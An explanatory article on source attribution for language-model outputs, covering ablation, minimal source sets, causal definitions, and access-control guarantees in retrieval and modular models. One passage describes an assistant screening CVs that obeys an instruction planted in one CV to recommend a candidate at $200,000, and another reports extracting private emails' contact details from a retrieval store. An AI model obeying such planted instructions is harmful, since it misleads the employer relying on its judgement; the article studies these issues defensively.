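# Source Attribution for Machine-Learning Outputs: Finding Which Documents or Training Examples an Output Depends On

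## What it means to ask where an output came from

Source attribution means finding which data a machine-learning system's output depends on. The data may be documents the system looked up to answer a question, or texts its model was trained on. An answer does not by itself show where it came from, and there are many possible sources. A company may keep millions of files, and developers train a single large model on trillions of words.

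*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which someone needs to know where an output came from. An office worker has an assistant program draft an email from files the worker is allowed to open. Before sending it, the worker wants to know which files the draft depends on. The recipient may not be allowed to read some of them, in which case the worker has to decide whether to share what they contain. Even if the recipient is allowed to read everything, the worker may want to be sure that the draft depends only on trustworthy documents.

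Suppose the draft is for a client and contains the sentence "The launch has moved to May." The worker's files include the minutes of a planning meeting, a budget and about forty old messages. To find out which of these, if any, led the assistant to write that sentence, we need to know roughly how the assistant writes.

### How a language model produces an answer

The assistant's text comes from a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller values for "your" and "that". The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a fresh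 distribution. With "all" in place, "the" rises to 0.77. Enough repetitions of this step make an email. (The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a different draft the second time. This makes it harder to tell what a draft depended on, because a change in wording may be due to chance. The probabilities are a steadier measure. Let Q be the request, C the context (the text that the model receives together with the request, such as the contents of files) and R the response, with tokens r₁ to rₙ. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. In the example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

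Over a few hundred tokens such a product becomes absurdly small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. A probability of 1 in 32,000, the figure in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), has a natural logarithm of −10.37, while the log-probability of "all the" is about −1.08. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios of probabilities, so a fall of 0.69 means that the text has become half as likely.

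The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and change the weights to make the correct next word more likely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions with good responses or a company's own correspondence. After this training, a model can answer many questions without consulting a document, and researchers call what it can state this way its parametric knowledge.

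Unlike a training example, text in the context doesn't change the model's weights. It shifts the probabilities while the model is reading it, and the effect is gone once the conversation ends. This makes a large practical difference for source attribution. To see what a draft would have looked like without a certain file in the context, one can delete the file and run the model again. Doing the same for a training example would strictly require training the model again.

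### Three places an answer can come from

The worker's emails were (one hopes) not in the pretraining data, and a model that finished training last year has nothing in its weights about last week's meeting. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way round both problems. Jurafsky and Martin describe its basic form, which for the email would go as follows:

1. The worker types a request.
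2. A search component, the retriever, compares the request with an index of the worker's files and returns the K passages that score as most relevant, where K is a number that the designers chose.
3. The program puts these passages into a prompt together with the request and a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question".
4. The language model writes its response, token by token, from the combined text.

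In the paper's example, the question is when *The Magic Flute* premiered, the retriever fetches passages about the opera, and the answer is 1791.

The list of K passages shows the sender only what the model was given. Retrievers return irrelevant and mistaken passages along with good ones, and a response may depend on very little of what they return. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response about the weather in Antarctica, where two of the 98 sentences in the context appeared to account for most of the response.

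The list also leaves out the training data. The sentence about May could have come from the retrieved minutes, or from fine-tuning data if the company fine-tuned the model on old correspondence about another launch that moved to May of a different year. It could also have come from pretraining alone, since the web has many examples of launches delayed by a month or two. In that case, the sentence doesn't depend on any of the company's files. The sources could also be mixed, with the phrasing from one and the date from another.

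### Causing a statement and supporting it

Asking which files a draft rests on can mean asking which files caused the draft or which files support it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two meanings in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution identifies the data that caused an output, while corroborative attribution identifies data that supports or implies the output, whether or not the model used it. Two research communities had been studying these problems largely separately, both under the name "attribution". One built systems that cite documents for their statements, and the other traced a model's behaviour back to its training examples.

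Corroboration is a relation between two texts. A document can corroborate a statement by containing its exact words, paraphrasing it, or logically implying it. The same documents would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it, and they may include documents that the system never trained on or retrieved.

An item's contribution to a particular system's output depends on what that system would have produced without the item. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data, so they compare the model with one trained without the item. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to items in the model's context.

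Attribution also depends on what counts as a different output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain training document, the document did not contribute under a test based on meaning, because the two answers mean the same thing. If it would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did contribute, because the original claim does not follow from that answer. A test based on probabilities can give different results, because it detects any large change in the probability of the original wording, even when the meaning stays the same. Most methods use probabilities, which are much easier to compute than sameness of meaning.

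Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results when a model misreads a source. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that the team discussed moving the launch to May and decided against it, but the model's draft says that the launch has moved to May. The minutes caused that sentence but do not support it. A corroborative method would search the files for support and perhaps find none, so the sender would learn that the sentence is doubtful but not how it got there. A contributive method would point to the minutes, and the sender would see the mistake on opening them.

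In May 2024, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president of the United States. Google returned an AI-written summary that gave the answer as one, Barack Obama, and cited a chapter in a scholarly book. According to The Independent's *Cats on the moon?*, the chapter mentioned this false theory without endorsing it. The National's *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (2024) gives the chapter's title, "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", which makes the misreading easy to imagine. The chapter clearly does not corroborate the statement. It probably caused the statement, but that is harder to be sure of, because the theory had circulated online for years and may well have been in the model's training data.

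Conversely, a medical assistant may produce a correct answer about drug interactions from its weights and then attach a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls this a correct but unfaithful citation.

The kind of attribution the sender needs depends on what they are worried about. Someone afraid of leaking a confidential file, or of relying on a planted one, needs to know what caused the draft. Someone who only wants to check the date can use a supporting document, even one the assistant never opened. Some work calls for both kinds, such as legal drafting, which Worledge and colleagues mention. A lawyer has to check that a generated document follows local law and also wants to know which earlier documents it borrows from.

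### Removing items and running the model again

The obvious way to test whether the book chapter caused Google's answer is to remove the chapter and ask again. Researchers call this ablation, which means removing part of the data and measuring how the output, or its probability, changes. Leave-one-out ablation removes one item at a time.

For the email, one would keep the draft's wording fixed and compute its log-probability twice, once with the full context and once without the minutes. If the sentence about May scores −1.5 with the full context and −8.5 without the minutes, the difference of 7 means that removing them made the sentence about 1,100 times less likely, so the minutes clearly mattered. If removing the budget shifts the score by only 0.1, the budget hardly mattered. The calculation works for the whole draft or for a single sentence, using that sentence's probability given the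 context, the request and the preceding part of the draft. However, if the draft has already mentioned a launch in May, the model can repeat the date from its own earlier words, and removing the minutes at that point will seem to change little.

Before removing anything, one must choose the size of the pieces. An item, the unit that an attribution can name, may be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. In search engines, a "document" is whatever unit the system indexes, and it may be no longer than a paragraph. For the sender's worry about access, whole files are the natural items, because permissions usually attach to files. Someone checking a date would rather have the relevant sentence than a forty-page file. But smaller items require more runs of the model. Five files of forty sentences each take five extra runs if the items are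 files and two hundred if they are sentences. Even sentences may be too large, since van Dort and Heuss count sentence-level ablation among the coarse methods that can miss subtle influences.

A near-zero change in the output after removing a passage is harder to interpret than a large one, because the same fact may also be in the model's weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library for handling tables. If the model also learned this in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, and the passage gets about the same score as an irrelevant one.

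Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, and want a method to give the passage a high score whenever its information helps produce a correct answer. Which method is better depends on the purpose. Someone checking the statement about pandas needs a score that doesn't hide the best evidence for it. The plain removal test is more useful to a sender who asks whether the draft needed anything from the confidential minutes, provided that no other file contains the same information.

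If a model answers "Paris" with or without a passage naming Paris, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, but changing the passage to name Rome can show whether the model follows it or keeps its original answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 120 questions that it could already answer from its weights. Given an altered passage, the model followed the passage on 75 questions, kept its original answer on 37 and gave some other response on 8. On a second, larger set of questions it followed the passage about 94% of the time, so the rate at which a model follows its documents over its training doesn't seem to be fixed. The content of the passage mattered, not just its presence. In a subset of 113 questions from the first set, the share of answers that followed the altered passage fell from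 64% to 32% when the researchers shuffled the passage. As Yu and colleagues point out, the swap shows how the model behaves when the evidence changes, but not where the first "Paris" came from.

Files can also duplicate one another. If the news that the launch has moved is in both the minutes and a forwarded message, removing either one may leave the output unchanged, while removing both changes it a great deal. Testing items one at a time would miss the output's dependence on them, so attribution has to consider sets of items. Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Worledge and colleagues use "source" for a single item, such as a sentence or a training document, but Wutschitz and colleagues use it for a subset of the data from which the system would have produced the same output as from all of it. From here on, "item" means the single unit and "source set" means such a subset.

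## Defining the set of sources of an output

To define a source set exactly, Wutschitz and colleagues treat a machine-learning system as a function f, which takes a question x, a dataset D and the group of users U who are asking, and returns an output. (The users matter because they may not have access to all of D.) A source set of the output is any D′ within D for which

f(x, D′, U) = f(x, D, U)

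In the email example, x is the request and D holds the worker's files.

The full dataset D is always a source set, because replacing D with itself changes nothing, so every output has at least one source set. But naming all the data is little help to a worker who has to check the files before sending the draft. A minimal source set, which contains no smaller source set, is more useful to the worker.

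The equation compares only the two outputs, not how the system produced them. Wutschitz and colleagues accordingly describe a source as data that "could have been used to produce the output", whether or not the system did use it. An example in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) illustrates the difference. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3. A system that computes it adds up all five numbers, but a list containing only the number 3 has the same average, so {3} is a source set. Lin and colleagues, whose method looks for the sentences of a text that reproduce a model's answer, admit that a result like {3} is not very useful. They recommend the method for questions such as "extract all the dates in this text", where a person can usually check the answer against the passage that reproduces it.

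### Sufficient sets and necessary items

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use an example with invented personal records. The question asks for the social security numbers and dates of birth of two people, and there are four documents. (The letter D now stands for a document, not for the dataset.)

- A gives both facts about person 1.
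- B gives person 2's social security number.
- C gives person 2's date of birth.
- D gives both facts about person 2.

If a system answers correctly whenever it has the facts, five of the sixteen possible subsets of the four documents are source sets: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. Only {A, D} and {A, B, C} are minimal. {A, B, C} is larger than {A, D}, but removing any one of its documents leaves a set that is not a source set.

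Leave-one-out ablation removes one document at a time and checks whether the system can still answer. Without A, it can't answer for person 1. If B or C is removed, it can still take person 2's details from D, and if D is removed, it can piece them together from B and C. The test therefore identifies only A. But A alone has the information for only half of the question, so {A} is not a source set.

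Worledge and colleagues define an attribution set as all the items whose individual scores reach a cutoff. This definition has the same problem if an item's score is the effect of removing only that item. B, C and D all score zero, so a cutoff low enough to include them would also include every irrelevant document.

Leave-one-out ablation fails here because it tests whether each item is necessary, while a source set has to be sufficient. A is necessary because every source set contains it. Person 2's details are overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of documents is enough to produce them and no single document is needed. If a source set always remains sufficient when items are added, leave-one-out ablation finds exactly the items that all the minimal source sets share. With enough duplication, these sets may have no items in common, and the test then returns an empty list even though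 the answer came directly from the files.

The choice of minimal set to report depends on why someone wants the sources. If D is a confidential personnel file and the other three documents are not confidential, {A, B, C} shows that the same answer is available without D. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want a system to find all the minimal sets and let the application choose among them. However, {A, B, C} is not evidence that the model wrote the original answer without using D. A worker who needs to be sure that an answer doesn't use D has to discard the original and generate a new one without D.

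### How equal the outputs have to be

Because the assistant picks its words partly at random, Wutschitz and colleagues' function f returns a probability distribution over outputs, and their equation requires two distributions to be identical. Language models almost never satisfy this, because every word of a prompt enters into the calculation of the words that follow. Deleting "please" from a message might move the probability of "May" from 0.9000 to 0.8998. Under the strict equation, the output would then depend on almost every word in the prompt, so a usable definition must allow small differences between the distributions. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracking information through language models, considers a complete absence of influence too strong a target for the same reason.

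One way to set it is to keep the original answer fixed and ask how well the model predicts it from the smaller set. Siddiqui and colleagues use perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the answer's tokens a probability of one half on average. Write C for the full context, S for a subset of it and y for the answer. Then S is good enough if

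perplexity(y | x, S) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

where λ is the tolerance. They set it to 0.2 in one experiment.

An average over tokens can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a 100-token email draft has a perplexity of 1.5, and removing the minutes cuts the probability of "May" from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probabilities of the other 99 tokens unchanged. The perplexity rises only to about 1.61. With a tolerance of 0.2, the files without the minutes would count as a source set, even though the email's one important fact came from the minutes. In a five-token answer with the same initial perplexity, the same change would raise the perplexity to nearly 6. It is safer to test one sentence at a time, or only the words that matter. Siddiqui and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on λ, and that the best value was much higher for questions about news articles than for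 the short personal records.

Lin and colleagues instead tolerate differences in wording. They generate a new answer from the smaller set and accept the set if that answer means the same as the original, so "year 2012" counts as equal to "2012". A language model judges whether the meanings match. On 2,000 labelled pairs of texts, the models they tried as judges agreed with the labels about 94% of the time, so a search that makes hundreds of comparisons will probably include a few mistakes.

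The definition has to allow for some variation in wording in any case, because if it required an exact match, even the full data would sometimes fail to be a source set for its own answer. Lin and colleagues ran the same questions on the same texts 50 times, with the models set to choose the most probable token at every step. This removes all randomness in principle, but rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The most common wording accounted for between 93% and 99% of the runs, depending on the model and the documents.

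Comparing finished answers also hides changes in confidence. If removing the minutes lowers the probability of "May" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still write "May", so the minutes are left out of the minimal set even though they made the answer much more likely.

### Adding an item can spoil a source set

A set that contains a source set is not always a source set itself. Suppose the worker's files include three messages, in this order: "The launch moves to May", "Scrap that, we're keeping March" and "Final decision: May". Given all three, the assistant writes May. It also writes May from the first message alone, so that message is a source set. Given the first two messages, it writes March, so those two together are not a source set.

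Lin and colleagues measured how often adding sentences to a set that reproduces an answer changes that answer. They started from small sets, drew 100 random larger sets containing each one, and asked the model again. Depending on the model, it still gave an equivalent answer for between 88% and 94% of the larger sets. Adding extra sources to a reported set as a precaution will therefore sometimes make it wrong.

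It also becomes harder to check that a source set is minimal. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 have an average of 3, as do the subsets {1, 5} and {2, 4}, but removing any single number from the full set changes the average. Lin and colleagues call a set "minimal" if removing any single item changes the answer, and "strictly minimal" if no smaller subset gives the same answer. The definition of a minimal source set above requires strict minimality. The two tests agree if adding items to a source set always produces another source set, because then, whenever a smaller subset preserves the answer, removing any one item outside that subset also preserves it.

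Lin and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough. It requires that one can get from every source set to the full text by adding sentences one at a time, with a source set at each step. In their tests, about 97% to 99% of tasks met it. But even under this condition, a set that has survived one-at-a-time removal is not guaranteed to be minimal in the strict sense, because the path from a smaller source set to the full text may bypass it. For example, suppose a text has four sentences, a, b, c and d, and its source sets are {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and all four. Each has a path to the full text. Removing any one sentence from {a, c, d} leaves a set that is not a source set, yet {a, c, d} contains the source set {a}. This probably matters little in practice.

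### When the empty set is enough

If a model answers "Paris" without being given any document, the empty set satisfies the equation. Because the empty set is a subset of every other source set, it is the only minimal one, and the report omits every document that names Paris.

The definition represents parametric knowledge as an empty source set, so what counts as parametric depends on what D contains. In the retrieval systems that Wutschitz and colleagues describe, D contains the users' own documents, while the model's weights come from public data and belong to the fixed function f. An empty source set then means that the output needed none of the users' documents. If D also included the training data, the empty set would correspond to a model that had learned nothing, and "Paris" would have source sets among the web pages the model was trained on.

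A model may still use its documents when the source set is empty. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, factual questions with five retrieved passages each. They then ran the same kind of swap as Yu and colleagues, replacing the original value throughout the passages with a false one, usually a date. For 220 of the claims they examined, the model could produce the original value without any passages, so the empty set was enough. On 191 of those 220, the model still switched to the false value when it appeared in the passages.

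The result of a swap also depends on how far the new value is from the original. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the model kept the original date in 4.6% of the claims they could classify, compared with 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. A person who trusts a document until it becomes implausible would behave in much the same way, and it would be odd to say that this person had never used the document.

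### Witnesses in databases

Database researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem long before language models. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, an account of which records explain why a row appears in a query's result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates it with an online travel portal that has one table of agencies with their phone numbers and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours appears in the result because the first table has a record for the agency and the second has two boat tours under its name, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey.

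A witness is a set of records from which the query would still return the row. The two minimal witnesses for BayTours are the agency record with the Santa Cruz tour and the agency record with the Monterey tour. The sets {A, D} and {A, B, C} follow the same pattern. Lineage, an older notion, would list all three records together, without showing that only one of the tours is needed.

A witness accounts for a single row, whereas a source set has to reproduce the whole output. For an email, the closest equivalent of a witness is a source set for one sentence, which is often much smaller than a source set for the full draft. The problem with the three messages also doesn't arise here, because Cheney and colleagues consider only queries for which adding records never removes a row from the result. Any set that contains a witness is therefore also a witness. The empty set is a witness only if the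 row would appear whatever the tables contained, for example because someone wrote its values into the query itself. A fact stored in a model's weights is similar, because the model can state it without any source in its input.

Another difference is that people can read a query, and why-provenance follows the steps written in it. Two queries that always return the same rows can therefore have different why-provenance. Suppose a table contains the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). One query returns every row, and another returns every row after needlessly pairing it with each row that begins with the same number. For the output row (1, 2), the first query's why-provenance has one witness, which contains only the row (1, 2). The second query's why-provenance also includes a witness made up of both rows. The minimal witnesses are the same for both queries because they depend only on what a query computes.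 Minimal source sets also depend only on what a model computes, so two language models with identical behaviour would have identical source sets, even if one copied a date from the minutes and the other recalled it from training.

### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle overdetermination. Roughly, in their 2005 version, an item is a cause of an output if we can change some of the other items without affecting the output, and the output then depends on that item. Document D is a cause because removing B leaves the answer intact, and then removing D loses person 2's social security number. B and C are causes because the answer depends on each of them once D is removed. All four documents are causes, and an irrelevant fifth would not be. This definition is better than leave-one-out ablation for someone who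 wants a complete list of the documents involved, though it doesn't show which of them are enough together to produce the answer.

Halpern's 2015 revision instead uses the minimal sets whose joint removal changes the output. Here they are {A}, {B, D} and {C, D}, each of which includes at least one member of both minimal source sets. Cheney and colleagues describe the same requirement for deleting a row from a query's result, which means removing at least one record from every minimal witness. A company that wants its assistant to stop giving out person 2's details would need this kind of list, since deleting D alone would not stop it.

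The definition can also distinguish an actual cause from something that would have had the same effect. Two children throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone smashes it just before the second arrives. Either throw would have been enough, so removing either one doesn't show which broke the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's definition can count only the first throw as the cause, because their causal model includes whether each stone hits, and we can hold fixed the fact that the second never did. Making the same distinction between the minutes and a forwarded message with the same date would require knowing which of them the model copied from, and rerunning the model with different files doesn't settle that.

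### Visible use and measured influence

Some researchers start from the output itself. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies which of the values that a program inserts into a prompt, such as a user's message, "reach" the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines an inserted text as reaching the output if the output visibly reflects it, and not if the model ignored it. The output may copy, translate or summarise the text, or the text may determine a decision, a computed value, the format or a quantity such as the length.

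People or language models can apply this definition by reading the prompt and the output, without running anything again. In the first of the two papers, Xu and colleagues had three language models sort 8,119 pairs of an inserted text and an output into 25 categories, such as "Translation", "Binary Decision" and "Ignored". The models' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 7% of the pairs, the inserted text did not reach the output.

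Reach applies to one item at a time, and duplicates don't affect it. In the four-document example, the answer reflects all four documents, so all four reach it. But reach doesn't distinguish very well between using a document and agreeing with it. If a passage names Paris and the model answers "Paris", a labeller who sees only the texts can't tell whether the model would have given that answer without the passage. Xu and colleagues choose to include such doubtful cases. They have a category for outputs that rest mostly on common knowledge, and they count the inserted text as reaching these outputs because it still influences which knowledge the model brings up.

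Refusals produce a sharper disagreement. Suppose one of the worker's files contains a request for something forbidden, so the assistant declines to write the draft. Without that file it would have written a normal email, so no set that lacks the file reproduces the refusal. Yet Xu and colleagues count refusals among the cases where the text does not reach the output, because its content doesn't appear there. That is reasonable for tracking confidential content through a program, but it leaves out the only file that explains why the worker has no draft.

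Mutual information measures how much one learns about one quantity by observing another, so it gives a degree of dependence rather than a yes or no. It is zero only if the two quantities are independent. Štorek and colleagues use it to estimate how much the output would reveal about a slight disturbance of the model's internal representation of some words in the prompt. In their example, an assistant screens job applicants, and it complies with an instruction planted in one CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The estimate is 82 bits for the planted instruction, 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for the rest of the text. These figures rank the parts of the prompt, but someone still has to set the limit on how many bits are acceptable.

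Measuring the effect of small disturbances can miss a decisive document. Suppose the criteria require five years of experience, the CV states two, and the model answers "no" with a probability of 0.999. Slightly changing the CV's representation will hardly change that probability, so the measured information is close to zero, even though a CV with six years of experience would have reversed the answer. The CV therefore affects the output and may well belong to every source set. Such confidence is common. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3-8B gave one token more than 99% of the probability in about one in five of the outputs they examined. Conversely, the word "please" may carry a little information about the next word without visibly affecting the answer.

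## What the system's design guarantees before any estimate

A company can often rule out most of its files as sources of a draft without running any tests. If the assistant searches only the files that the worker may open, no other file can have affected the draft. This guarantee comes from the system's design, so it holds for every answer and leaves fewer files to test.

### Labels and accessible data

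Wutschitz and colleagues give each item d a label ℓ(d), the set of users who may read it. Most companies' file systems already keep such lists. Suppose Ana, the worker who wants the draft, has three files with these readers:

- the minutes: Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev
- a message from the client: Ana, Ben and Chloe
- the budget: Ana and Ben

For a group of users U, the accessible data D_U consists of the items that every member of the group may read:

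D_U = {d in D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

Ana alone can read all three files. If Ana and Chloe write the email together, their accessible data is the minutes and the message, and if Dev joins them, only the minutes remain. Adding people to a group can shrink its accessible data but never enlarge it. When two groups U and V merge, they keep only what both could already read:

D_(U ∪ V) = D_U ∩ D_V

A system satisfies non-interference if the items outside D_U have no effect on what the group receives. Formally, for every question x, every group U, every pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

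if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

If someone adds, deletes or rewrites files that Ana can't read, every possible draft keeps exactly the same probability, so she can't learn anything about those files, whatever she asks the system.

D_U is therefore a source set, meaning that the system would have produced the same output from D_U as from all of D. Let D′ be D_U. The whole group may read every item in D_U, so the accessible part of D′ is also D_U. D′ and D then have the same accessible part, so by non-interference f(x, D_U, U) = f(x, D, U).

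This argument applies to any output, but at a big company D_U may contain hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check. Whether a system can guarantee a smaller set depends on how its data reaches the model.

### The smallest set each design can guarantee

If a company fine-tunes one model on all its files, every file can change the weights, and every answer depends on the weights, so the only certain source set is the whole dataset. Strictly, only people who are allowed to read all of it, if there are any, should use the model. The company can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this amounts to non-interference only if ε and δ are both zero, which means the private files have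 no effect on the model. With any larger values, each file may have had a little influence, so the certain source set is still the whole dataset.

Training a separate model on each group's accessible data satisfies non-interference and shrinks the guaranteed set to D_U. However, twenty users can form more than a million groups. Counting by data instead of by users doesn't help much. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into m security domains, each with its own permissions, and training a separate model for every combination of domains could require 2^m models. The company also has to train again whenever someone changes teams.

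Retrieval avoids this by keeping the private files out of the weights. One model, trained on public data, serves everyone. For each question, the retriever picks K documents from D_U, and only these reach the model. The design can therefore guarantee a source set of K documents, if the ranking meets a condition discussed below. Permission changes can take effect at the next question.

Nearest-neighbour language models also look up stored text, but they do so for every word they write. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, describe how this works. In advance, the system runs a language model over the stored text and saves a vector for each position, which represents the words up to that point, together with the word that came next. When the system is about to write a word, it computes a vector for its own text so far and finds the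 k stored positions with the nearest vectors. Each of these votes for the word that followed it, and nearer positions count for more. The system then mixes the result of the vote with the language model's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

If λ is 0.3, the neighbours give "May" a probability of 0.8 and the language model gives it 0.1, the mixture is 0.31.

This yields a separate list of sources for every word, which is more precise than one list of documents for the whole answer. But the lists are long. Huang and colleagues tried values of k from 64 to 2,048, so a hundred-word answer could draw on up to 204,800 stored positions. The guaranteed set must also include positions that raised the probability of other words, because they lowered the probability of the word the system wrote.

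A nearest-neighbour model satisfies non-interference only if the lookup skips text that the user may not read, so keeping private data outside the weights is not enough to protect it. Huang and colleagues tested a model with one private store shared by all users. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a store of emails from the energy company Enron, and then tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. They recovered 35 from this model, 28 from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same emails, and none from the original GPT-2.

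A designer can also keep datasets apart inside the weights. Tiwari and colleagues start from a public model and train one small module for each security domain. For each request, the system combines the k most relevant modules among those the user may access. Ten domains require ten modules instead of up to 1,024 models, and only k domains contribute to the answer at any one time.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a larger model of this kind for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each data owner trains a module on their own data while the rest of the model stays fixed. They also train a vector that helps the system choose when to use the module. The combined model has eight modules, one for public web text and seven for datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts, and it uses four at a time. Anyone who runs the model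 can remove a module and with it the influence of its data. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but changed its performance on unrelated tasks little.

A list of modules gives only a coarse indication of the sources, since each owner trained for 50 billion tokens. FlexOlmo also chooses its four modules separately for each token and each layer, so a long answer may well use all eight. The guaranteed set is then the entire training data again.

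An optional last step in FlexOlmo's training slightly weakens the guarantee that removing a module removes its data. The step adjusts all eight selection vectors together, using public texts that resemble the private datasets. Shi and colleagues find these texts with a classifier trained on the private data. After someone removes the news module, the other modules' vectors may therefore still reflect the news data a little. Skipping the step lowers the model's average score over 31 tasks only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

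### When the K documents really are a source set

The K retrieved documents are a source set if the system would give the same output with only those K in its files. The retriever would normally return all K again, since it has nothing else to choose from, but it might change their order. If each document's score depends only on the question and that document, the order is certain to stay the same, so the prompt and the probability of every output stay the same too. Adding back other files that Ana can read makes no difference either, since a file with a lower score can't displace any of the K.

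Retrievers that compare the question's vector with each document's vector separately meet this condition. Keyword search often doesn't, because the usual formulas give more weight to rare words and measure rarity over the whole collection. Suppose Ana searches 1,000 files for "Falcon launch", and 10 of them contain "Falcon" while 100 contain "launch". Let a word's weight be the base-10 logarithm of the number of files divided by the number that contain the word. "Falcon" then has a weight of 2 and "launch" a weight of 1, so a file that mentions only Falcon ranks above one that mentions only the launch. If the collection held only these two files, each word would appear in half of them, so the weights would be equal and the files would tie. The tie may put them in a different order, which would change the model's prompt.

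Files that Ana can't read can affect the ranking in the same way. Suppose another team adds 1,000 confidential files that all mention Falcon. The weight of "Falcon" drops to about 0.3 and the weight of "launch" rises to 1.3, which reverses the order of Ana's two files. From this she might guess that the other team has a project called Falcon. The system could restore non-interference by counting words only in the files Ana can read. Taking the word counts from a fixed public collection instead would also make each document's score independent of the other documents.

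The program also has to apply permissions before it searches. If it fetches the ten best matches from all the company's files and then removes the seven that Ana may not read, she gets three documents instead of ten.

Approximate search can cause a similar problem. Comparing a question with millions of vectors is slow, so many systems group the vectors into clusters in advance and search only the clusters whose centres are closest to the question. Every file in the index affects where the centres are, so a batch of new confidential files can move a centre far enough for the search to miss the minutes.

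Tiwari and colleagues had to deal with this when choosing among large numbers of modules. For each request, their system recomputes the cluster centres from only the domains the user may access. It still forms the clusters from all domains, so some dependence on inaccessible data seems to remain. Their score for a module also includes its domain's share of all accessible training data. This respects permissions, but removing a domain that played no part in an answer changes the other domains' shares, which can change which modules the system picks.

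Even with perfect retrieval, the guarantee covers only D, not the public pretraining data. It also holds only if the weights were trained solely on public data. If the company fine-tuned the model or the retriever on private files, all of those files belong in the guaranteed set. The request can also be a source, since if Ana pastes in a confidential paragraph, the draft may repeat it regardless of what the retriever returns.

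### A comparison with GPT-3

A small guaranteed source set is of little use if the system writes badly. In 2023, Wutschitz and colleagues compared the designs using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They treated scientific authors as users and assumed that each could read only the articles they had written or co-written. GPT-3 received the beginning of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The tests covered 1,926 articles from the publisher Elsevier and 50,019 from the arXiv repository. Training a separate model for each set of authors took a lot of computation, so they tested that design on only 50 randomly chosen abstracts.

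The table gives perplexities, where lower is better, when GPT-3 had the first quarter of the abstract.

| Version of GPT-3 | Elsevier, all | arXiv, all | Elsevier, 50 | arXiv, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data (zero-shot) | 10.5 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles | 10.3 | 13.5 | 9.97 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the authors' articles | – | – | 8.39 | 10.3 |
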